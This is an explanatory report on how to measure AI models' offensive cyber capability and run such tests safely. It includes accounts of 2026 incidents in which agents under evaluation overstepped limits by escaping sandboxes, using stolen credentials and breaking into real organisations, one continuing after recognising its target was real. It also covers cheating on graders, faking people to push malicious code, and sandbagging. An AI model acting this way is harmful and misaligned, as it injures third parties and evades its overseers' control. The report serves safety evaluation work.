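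The measured speed-up can depend heavily on whether timing stops at the first patch submitted or the first one that works. Suppose an engineer working alone submits a patch after 16 hours, and it passes both checks after 20. With a model, the engineer submits a first patch after one hour, but a new exploit gets past it. The second version breaks a feature that customers use, and the third passes both checks ten hours after the engineer started. The model makes patching 16 times faster if timing stops at the first submission, but only twice as fast if it stops at a working fix.

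The new attacks should be carried out by someone who did not write the patch but can read it, as real attackers can with open-source software. Testing cannot prove that a patch will stop every attack, so evaluators should set the attackers' time and budget beforehand and publish them with the result. Evaluators should also hide their own exploits from the defender, who could otherwise block only those inputs and leave the flaw in place.

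Evaluators should confirm that their checks fail the vulnerable version of a program, pass a good repair and fail a version that no longer works. Heldt and colleagues ran the same 41 checks on several versions of a program, including one they had deliberately made useless. The useless version passed seven of the security checks, since a program that does nothing can be hard to attack, but a separate check rejected it.

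Evaluators should define success as strictly for attacks as for repairs. If a crash counts as a successful attack but a repair has to survive hours of fresh attacks, the test will favour attack whatever the model can do. Evaluators should stop timing an attack only when the exploit achieves a stated goal with the system's normal defences switched on. Attackers and defenders should start with the same information about the same flaws.

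A laboratory test can't measure how long hospitals or water companies take to install a patch. Evaluators can record those times separately for each kind of owner and add them to the measured time for the fix. If the owners in the example needed 61 days to install the patch, the ten hours saved would shorten the defender's total time by less than 1%.

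## Do test scores predict speed in real operations?

Most published cyber scores are the share of tasks a model solved, so they don't measure time. AISI also publishes a cyber time horizon, in minutes and hours. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. It doesn't measure how fast the model works. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, which means that in AISI's test setup it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

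AISI estimates horizons from small, self-contained tasks, such as working out how a compiled program functions or attacking a website. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. The two rates lead to very different forecasts, since a horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

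The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work, using data from METR, a non-profit that pioneered the method.

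Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

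These models did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable over time, and says that without it models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But the limit is low. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit.

### Why a horizon is not time saved

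A horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, in the hours a human would need, but not how long the model takes. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so they would score the same on a measure of task difficulty, although one took almost three times as long as the other.

In an invented example, a task takes an expert four hours, and a model completes it 80% of the time. The expert lets the model try, spends half an hour checking the answer, and does the task by hand if the model has failed. If the model runs for half an hour, the average total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.8 hours, so the expert works 2.2 times as fast. If it runs for six hours, the average total is 7.3 hours, which is longer than the expert would take alone. Even a model that answered instantly and needed no checking would make the expert only five times as fast, because the expert would still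 do one task in five by hand.

Reliability on single tasks is also a poor guide to success in a long operation. If an attack needs ten tasks in a row and the model completes each with 80% reliability, it completes the whole attack only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), assuming one attempt per task and independent failures. At 95% reliability, it would complete the attack 60% of the time. A modest gain in reliability might barely change the model's time horizon, but it could matter a great deal to an attacker who wants to leave the agent running unattended.

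### Why scores can be too low

Testing with a small token budget can understate a model's ability. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours at 50% reliability with two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, so at Lyptus's doubling rate the fivefold increase in budget was equivalent to ten months of progress. An attacker can pay for the extra tokens. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens on its harder small tasks and 100 million in some cyber range runs, and recent models were probably still improving at that limit.

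A weak harness can have the same effect. Booz Allen argues that standard benchmarks fail to measure what models can do with a harness built for attack, though it also found that only one of the 18 models it tested could carry out every stage of an intrusion. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a novice who worked on hacking puzzles with an AI framework that couldn't operate a standard debugging tool correctly, so the novice had to calculate one value by hand. That puzzle took seven hours, compared with an average of three for other beginners. The harness clearly caused this delay, though one person's time is very weak evidence about AI in general.

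Safeguards lower scores too. In the earlier ExploitGym comparison, GPT-5.5 built no exploits with OpenAI's usual filters on. Evaluators can switch filters off, but a model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model detects that it is being tested and training has rewarded it for seeming harmless, it might fail tasks that it would complete for an attacker. Evaluators can check for this by presenting the same work as ordinary engineering, or by briefly training the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score after that training suggests that it already had the ability. Sandbagging is a reason to doubt only a model's failures, since it can't make a model look more capable than it is.

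### Why scores can be too high

Leaked answers are the best-known cause of inflated scores, and they may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% when OpenAI switched ExploitBench to recent flaws. Answers can also leak during a test. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND experiment in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left on the target machine. Evaluators therefore have to reset every machine between runs, or the second model they test will look faster than it is.

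Most tests also have nobody defending the network, so a model can fail and retry without consequence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt. With ten attempts, it succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Now suppose each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a security team that shuts the attacker out. The same model's chance of success in ten attempts falls to 34%, and further attempts barely raise it. A score that allows retries therefore needs a penalty for being noticed before it can predict anything about a defended network.

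AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That reasonably describes the models' abilities, since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the result. It's a less reliable forecast for real companies, because a capable security team could make the models do worse.

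### Old tests no longer separate models

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular also keeps private tasks to rule out leaked answers. Models scored near zero on the hard private tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, so leaked answers alone don't explain the rise. Irregular credits better harnesses as well as better models.

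Models are now nearing the maximum score on some of these private tasks as well. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on small tasks in network attack and vulnerability research, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. At evading detection the two models were level, with 52% and 51%. A developer who looked only at the first two categories would see perfect scores and miss the evidence that Astra would be no better than Sol at avoiding a security team. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of real targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

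Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." It also quotes David Slater, whose company, Armadin, sells automated attack testing. He says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and he wants new tests to measure how much effort and money a long attack takes. Slater has a commercial interest, but he is right about what to measure, because two models that both solve every task can still differ in time and cost, as the Astra models did.

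High scores on small tasks are also poor evidence of success in a whole operation. When Cybench scores reached 82% in November, Irregular still found that models wrote good individual commands but failed to keep track of the network or find another approach when a route was blocked. A developer who took the Cybench score as a forecast of success in whole operations would have been too early then, but roughly right by April, when Mythos Preview finished AISI's The Last Ones.

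### People with and without a model

Uplift studies are closer to real operations than any benchmark, because they measure what people achieve. The best one on cyber attack is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people of different skill levels challenges in network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half of the participants had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

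Some of the challenges formed three complete attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither speed-up was statistically significant. The gains in completing whole attacks generally weren't significant either.

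The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If about half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 novices, and chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about 22 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore easily have missed a true gain of 18 points.

Comparing only the people who finished also distorts the measured speed-up. Suppose ten novices work without AI and two finish, in two and four hours. With AI, the same two would finish in one and two hours, and four others who would have failed without it finish in five, six, six and seven. The average time among finishers rises from 3 hours to 4.5, even though AI slowed nobody down and doubled the speed of the two who could already do the task. The true speed-up among RAND's novices could be higher than 2.2 if AI helped slower novices finish.

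Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The speed-ups therefore apply to the commercial products of 2025 and understate how much the same models could have sped participants up without safeguards.

No public study appears to have repeated such a trial with 2026 models. Sperisen and colleagues came closest by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person had to restart stuck processes but gave no meaningful advice about hacking. People using chatbots had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed.

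This is the strongest evidence that the trial's weak results are out of date. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared two groups of people. It also can't show how much of the change came from the newer models, because the participants had chatbots, while the 2026 models worked as agents that could run their own commands. Running Opus 4.1 in the same agent harness would have separated the two causes with little extra work.

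The remaining studies disagree about who benefits most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest on Hack The Box in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many of the 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained and less skilled ones did worse, whereas the results of RAND's trial leaned towards larger gains for novices. RAND assigned its participants to groups, but the article gives no sign that Hack The Box did, so teams that chose to use AI may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The tools also differed, and a novice may find a chatbot easier to question than an agent that has taken a wrong approach.

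*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an assistant that recorded players' conversations during a live contest. The researchers used 2,299 messages to trace whether the person or the AI chose each next step. Similar records from an uplift trial could show whether the AI saved a player hours of work or led them to spend hours following a bad suggestion.

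There is even less evidence about defenders. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model did better on routine tasks, such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against zero-days, they sometimes followed wrong advice. The results cover accuracy but not speed. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out AI's help to defenders, so neither RAND study can show whether the gap between attackers and defenders grew.

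### What people see in the field

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts and backed by more than 30 countries, found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. It reached no conclusion about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

Later accounts agree that attacks have become faster. In July 2026 Will Loucks, an intelligence official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, said attackers were moving through every stage of an operation faster than two years earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said its members reported attackers using AI to work "faster and at a slightly bigger scale", but not yet the flood of attacks that analysts had predicted.

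The security company Rapid7 claims in *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) that the time between exposure and damage has shrunk from weeks to days and sometimes minutes. It credits automation, AI and the growth of organised cybercrime together, so readers can't work out AI's share. Criminals now buy stolen passwords and ready-made tools from one another, which saves time with or without a language model, and most of the observed fall in exploitation times came before capable AI agents existed.

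Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) also finds that weak credentials, unpatched systems and exposed services still account for most successful intrusions. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit, so a model that builds exploits ten times as fast would save them no time. This may be one reason Daniel's members saw only a modest change even though test scores rose steeply in 2026.

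Individual cases are also hard to interpret. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. That is fast for one person, but nobody knows how many organisations the same criminal would have extorted without the agent.

The usual field statistics can mislead too. Dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before someone discovers the intrusion, falls if attackers do their damage sooner or if defenders spot them sooner, so a shorter average could mean that either side had improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses dwell times from Mandiant to estimate how long attackers work towards a goal, but treats them only as a proxy because Mandiant did not collect them to study AI.

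A better comparison would use the models' uneven abilities. Suppose a new model is much better at exploiting browser flaws but no better at using stolen passwords. If attackers have the model and it matters in practice, they should exploit browser flaws faster after its release, while password attacks should take about as long as before. If both get faster, something else is probably responsible. Developers could make this comparison possible by publishing which types of flaw their model handles well, though attackers would also read the list.

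### Turning a score into a risk

A test score is only one part of the estimate of harm that a release decision needs. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the thresholds at which AI companies say a model becomes dangerous and found them weakly connected to evidence. Most use general phrases, such as "meaningful uplift". A few could be tested by measuring time or money. For example, the AI company Magic sets one threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker spends to find new zero-days, and Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find.

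Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to connect test scores to harm. Such a network divides an attack into uncertain events and gives each a probability that depends on the events before it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses past cases and threat reports to build a baseline network for attacks with little or no AI, then adjusts it using a model's scores on Cybench or BountyBench. For one scenario, its researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They also tried using language models in place of the experts.

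A simple chain with invented numbers illustrates this. The second column assumes the model can speed up exploit building under real conditions.

| Event, given that the one above has happened | Without the model | With a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a usable flaw | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker has an exploit before the target installs the patch | 20% | 60% |
| The exploit gets the attacker into the network | 50% | 50% |
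| Attacker reaches valuable data before defenders react | 30% | 30% |
| All four | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Before the test, experts think there is a 30% chance that the model is capable. They expect a capable model to pass the test 90% of the time, and an incapable one to pass 20% of the time because of leaked answers or unrealistic conditions. If the model passes, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is capable to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 66%. The risk per attack is 4.5% with a capable model and 1.5% with an incapable one, so the overall risk is then 0.66 × 4.5% + 0.34 × 1.5%, or about 3.5%. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls to 5% and the overall risk to about 1.7%.

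This method lets people see and dispute each number. For example, if their estimates of the probability of the last event in the table range from 10% to 60%, the risk after a pass ranges from 1.2% to 7%. That sixfold range is much wider than the difference in risk between passing and failing. A developer in this position would learn more from one test against active defenders than from another hundred puzzles.

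The chain above assumes that the model helps only with the exploit, but a model that builds exploits well may also be good at avoiding detection, in which case the last probability should rise too. The experts have seen few AI-assisted attacks, and a Delphi study can bring their estimates closer together without giving them new information. Cybench is also a poor input for new models, because models of very different ability can get the same score near the maximum. The best check would be for developers to record their forecasts at release and compare them with attacks a year later.

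### Arguing from a failed test

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for a cyber safety case based on inability, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The developer first describes the ways the model could cause serious harm, then chooses proxy tasks to test for the abilities each of them requires. If the model fails these tasks under sound test conditions, the developer concludes that it lacks the abilities and so can't cause the harm.

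The reasoning is sound when a proxy task is clearly easier than the real attack. A model that can't exploit a known flaw with all defences off is unlikely to exploit an unknown one with them on. The template also requires the developer to state each assumption, so critics can challenge the weakest, which is usually that evaluators elicited the model's full capability.

The result in the invented example above depends heavily on that assumption. A failed test lowered the chance that the model was capable from 30% to 5%, because a capable model would pass nine times out of ten. If a small budget and a weak harness meant that a capable model passed only four times out of ten, a failed test would lower the chance only to 24%. The same test result would then give the developer very little evidence that the model was not capable.

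RAND's experiments show how quickly an inability case can go out of date. In January 2026 a developer could have cited as evidence the 157 people who almost never completed the harder attacks, even with the chatbots of the time. By April a public model in an ordinary programming harness was completing them in under an hour. An inability case therefore needs a margin and an expiry date. If the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a new model could exceed a margin of one doubling in less than five months. The current model could exceed it sooner, because Lyptus more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, just by raising the token budget.

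This argument mostly fails for the strongest models of late 2026. A developer can't claim that its model is unable to do tasks it completes every time, so it has to make a narrower claim, such as that the model can't break into fully hardened targets. Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra supports a claim of that kind, but Haigh's warning about ordinary British companies shows that such a claim would leave out many organisations.

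## How can the test be run without breaking into real systems?

Evaluators measure what a model can do by giving it realistic targets and switching off many of its safeguards. In 2026, agents tested this way broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Whether such a break-in is a crime depends mainly on authorisation, meaning permission from whoever controls the computer. An attack that is lawful on one server because its owner agreed to it may be a crime on a neighbouring server.

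### Authorisation

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. Evaluators therefore need to know exactly which parts of which machines they may attack. They can usually attack a phone they bought for a test, but not the maker's servers that it connects to. To attack a hosted service, they need the operator's consent, either in a contract or through the published rules of a bug bounty programme.

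Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. An evaluator who used a model to find flaws in a product and report them could fit that description. The policy is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into an unrelated company during a test, because nobody was investigating that company's security. The policy also doesn't stop the company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and the department can change it.

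Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they do. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research, so wanting to improve security doesn't make unauthorised access lawful. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report flaws and meet certain safeguards. British evaluators should check whether it has become law before they rely on it. Even if it has, it might not cover an agent that attacks a third party's system.

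### Who answers for the agent?

Courts can't punish a model, so they would have to look at what people at the developer or the evaluator knew and intended. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, concludes from older cases that liability may depend on how predictable the harm was and how the people in charge responded to warnings. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire, but the jury acquitted it. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company. But a California jury convicted a dog owner whose animals killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings.

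All three cases concerned deaths, and the basic hacking offences require more than recklessness. The American offence requires intentional access, and the British one requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. An evaluator who carelessly left a test network connected to the internet would probably have neither that intent nor that knowledge. An evaluator who saw an agent attacking a real company and let it continue would be at much greater legal risk.

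The law is unsettled on several points. One of Anthropic's models identified its target as real and continued, so a court might have to decide whether a model's finding counts as the company's knowledge. Responsibility may also be divided between the developer that supplied the model, the firm that built the test environment and whoever wrote the instructions. Supplying the model would seldom make a developer an accomplice, because American law generally requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping the crime. A victim could more plausibly sue for negligence and use a failure to check the network connection as evidence.

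Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That may influence a prosecutor's decision, but neither country's basic offence requires malice.

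### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 known flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they obtained both and began searching outside services for answers to their tasks.

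The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Hard tasks contributed to this behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the secret code by cheating, but they continued because they had read ExploitGym's public documentation and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra attacks couldn't have improved the agents'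 scores. Evaluators should let agents report without penalty that they can't solve a task, and should stop runs that continue for a long time without progress.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI also missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after an outage, rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests. By July 8 the agents were online again. An evaluator who sees one agent go online without permission should stop every similar test until someone understands how it happened.

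OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that it had broken into three real organisations across six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment.

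In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the invented target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

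The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs but did not stop. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that they do.

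Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That explanation is persuasive for how the attacks began, since the models had false information about where they were, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out the truth. Evaluators can't rely on a model to notice their mistakes, so they need to test the network connection themselves before each series of runs and check that no invented company shares a name or web address with a real one.

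Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but evaluators run these tests many times. If that rate applied independently to every run, a series of 10,000 would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. In practice, the risk would be concentrated in badly configured environments, as the four runs with the same invented company illustrate.

AISI's case was different because it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

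In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says this often depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

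According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and plans to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It has since shown that a demanding test can work offline by running Zero Energy without internet access. Help Net Security reports that the models built or repaired their own tools, and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in every run.

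On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website, again because an invented target had the same name as the site and the test machines were online by mistake. The models found and used credentials for the site, and Irregular has identified no effect beyond the site's own data. It also told OpenAI of related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment.

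Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between July and October. His own tally puts the true number above 80, but his company sells security services.

The organisations running the tests were slow to notice the attacks.

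| Tests | Internet access | Attacks on outsiders began | Testers noticed | What alerted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Meant to be blocked | July 9 | July 19 | An alert on OpenAI's own network |
| Anthropic, at Irregular | On by mistake | April | July 23–24 | A review of old records |
| AISI, cyber ranges | On deliberately | July 25 | July 28 | General security monitoring |

AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the activity, but it would have needed live monitoring to prevent the first three days of it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so evaluators can't rely on outsiders to warn them.

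### Staying in scope

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI used a simulation to test for the kind of behaviour it had seen by accident in July. AISI gave agents a cyber task and a simulated internet with invented projects and developers, so an attack on an outsider could not hurt anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such behaviour.

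AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The reply makes the main result harder to interpret, because a human tester might also have read it as permission to go ahead. Testers could run a second version in which the automatic reply is "no" and count how often the model obeys.

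AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Other models showed similar behaviour on the real internet in the July incident, so AISI thinks Astra might attempt this outside a simulation.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and left out the independent findings, though OpenAI described them in the accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI later added a caution to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

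Evaluators need containment even for a model with a perfect record. If a model stays in scope in all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 23,500, the frequency of break-ins in Anthropic's review, evaluators would need about 70,000 runs without a failure, which they can't realistically do for every type of task.

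The results of an admissibility test should include how reliably the model stays within its permitted scope, because this affects how much it helps defenders. A company that hires a penetration tester gives permission for its own systems only. If the tester's model leaves its scope in 6.3% of jobs, the chance of at least one unauthorised attack over ten jobs is 48%. At a rate of 29.2%, the chance is 97%. AISI's rates come from one type of task with the filters off, so they don't predict how often customers would have this problem. But even a model with a much lower rate would be hard to use lawfully without constant supervision, which takes time the model was supposed to save.

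When an agent leaves the test's scope, it also corrupts the measurement of speed. If it finds the answer on somebody else's server, its time does not measure how fast it can build an exploit. Evaluators should count such a run as unsolved and report the departure separately. Discarding these runs would mostly remove the hardest tasks and make the model look faster than it is.

### The federal practices as a checklist

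On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. They define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's limits or controls. (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If they do, a victim's lawyers could use them even though they are voluntary.

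The agencies arrange their practices under five headings, from preparing to reporting. The table lists the practices in the order an evaluator would need them, keeps the agencies' numbering, and adds some precautions drawn from the 2026 incidents.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the scope | List every system the agent may attack and every outside service it may use, and get each owner's written permission | 3, with permission added |
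| 2. Assess the risk | Consider what the agent could do if the controls failed, and have senior leaders approve the start | 2 |
| 3. Build the enclosure | Use machines that serve for one run, give the agent the least access it needs, and pass any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations | 1 |
| 4. Attack the enclosure | Have people and, where safe, AI systems try to defeat the controls, and look for real organisations that share an invented name | 1, with the name check added |
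| 5. Instruct the agent | State the limits, confirm that a permitted solution exists, and provide a way to give up | Added |
| 6. Watch the run | Monitor the model, harness, machine and network live, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them | 3 and 4 |
| 7. Stop | Shut down the run automatically, pause similar agents, and cancel any credentials they reached | 6 |
| 8. Keep the evidence | Save the logs, the model and the test environment, and check similar runs for the same behaviour | 5 |
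| 9. Notify | Tell affected owners, make any reports the law requires, share details with the government voluntarily, and inform the public where appropriate | 8, 9 and 10 |

The agencies put defining the scope under detection because a monitor can't detect departures from a scope that hasn't been defined. In a lawful test, the scope has to be defined first, because testers can't ask an owner for permission without saying what the agent will attack.

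For step 6, the agencies suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent should never be, so that any contact with one raises an alarm. They also warn that an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitoring system that reads it. Step 7 has to be automatic because agents can act faster than people respond. Participants at a NIST workshop raised this concern about speed, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

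Under Practice 7, evaluators restarting after an incident should rebuild from versions they have verified, confirm that every control works, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's agents were back online by July 8, within days of the first repair, so a successful replay could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want independent auditors to assess the controls, which makes sense because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed their shared mistake.

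The definition of an incident excludes actions that the agent was instructed to take, whether by the operator or by "any adversarial source", such as malicious text that the agent read. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated over an unauthorised action until another told it to go ahead. It is unclear whether the second agent was an adversarial source. Evaluators should record such cases as incidents anyway, because the victim suffers the same harm.

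The Mitiga executive objects that the document addresses laboratories and not their victims. This is partly unfair, because practice 8 tells operators to notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through. He objects more convincingly that the layers the agencies want monitored do not include accounts and access tokens. Agents used other people's credentials in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Evaluators can close this gap by giving each agent its own short-lived credentials and raising an alarm if it uses any others.

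He also gives an example of slow notification. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that an agent had broken into the government's Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic did better in July, when it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations three days after identifying the last incident.

### When the test finds a real flaw

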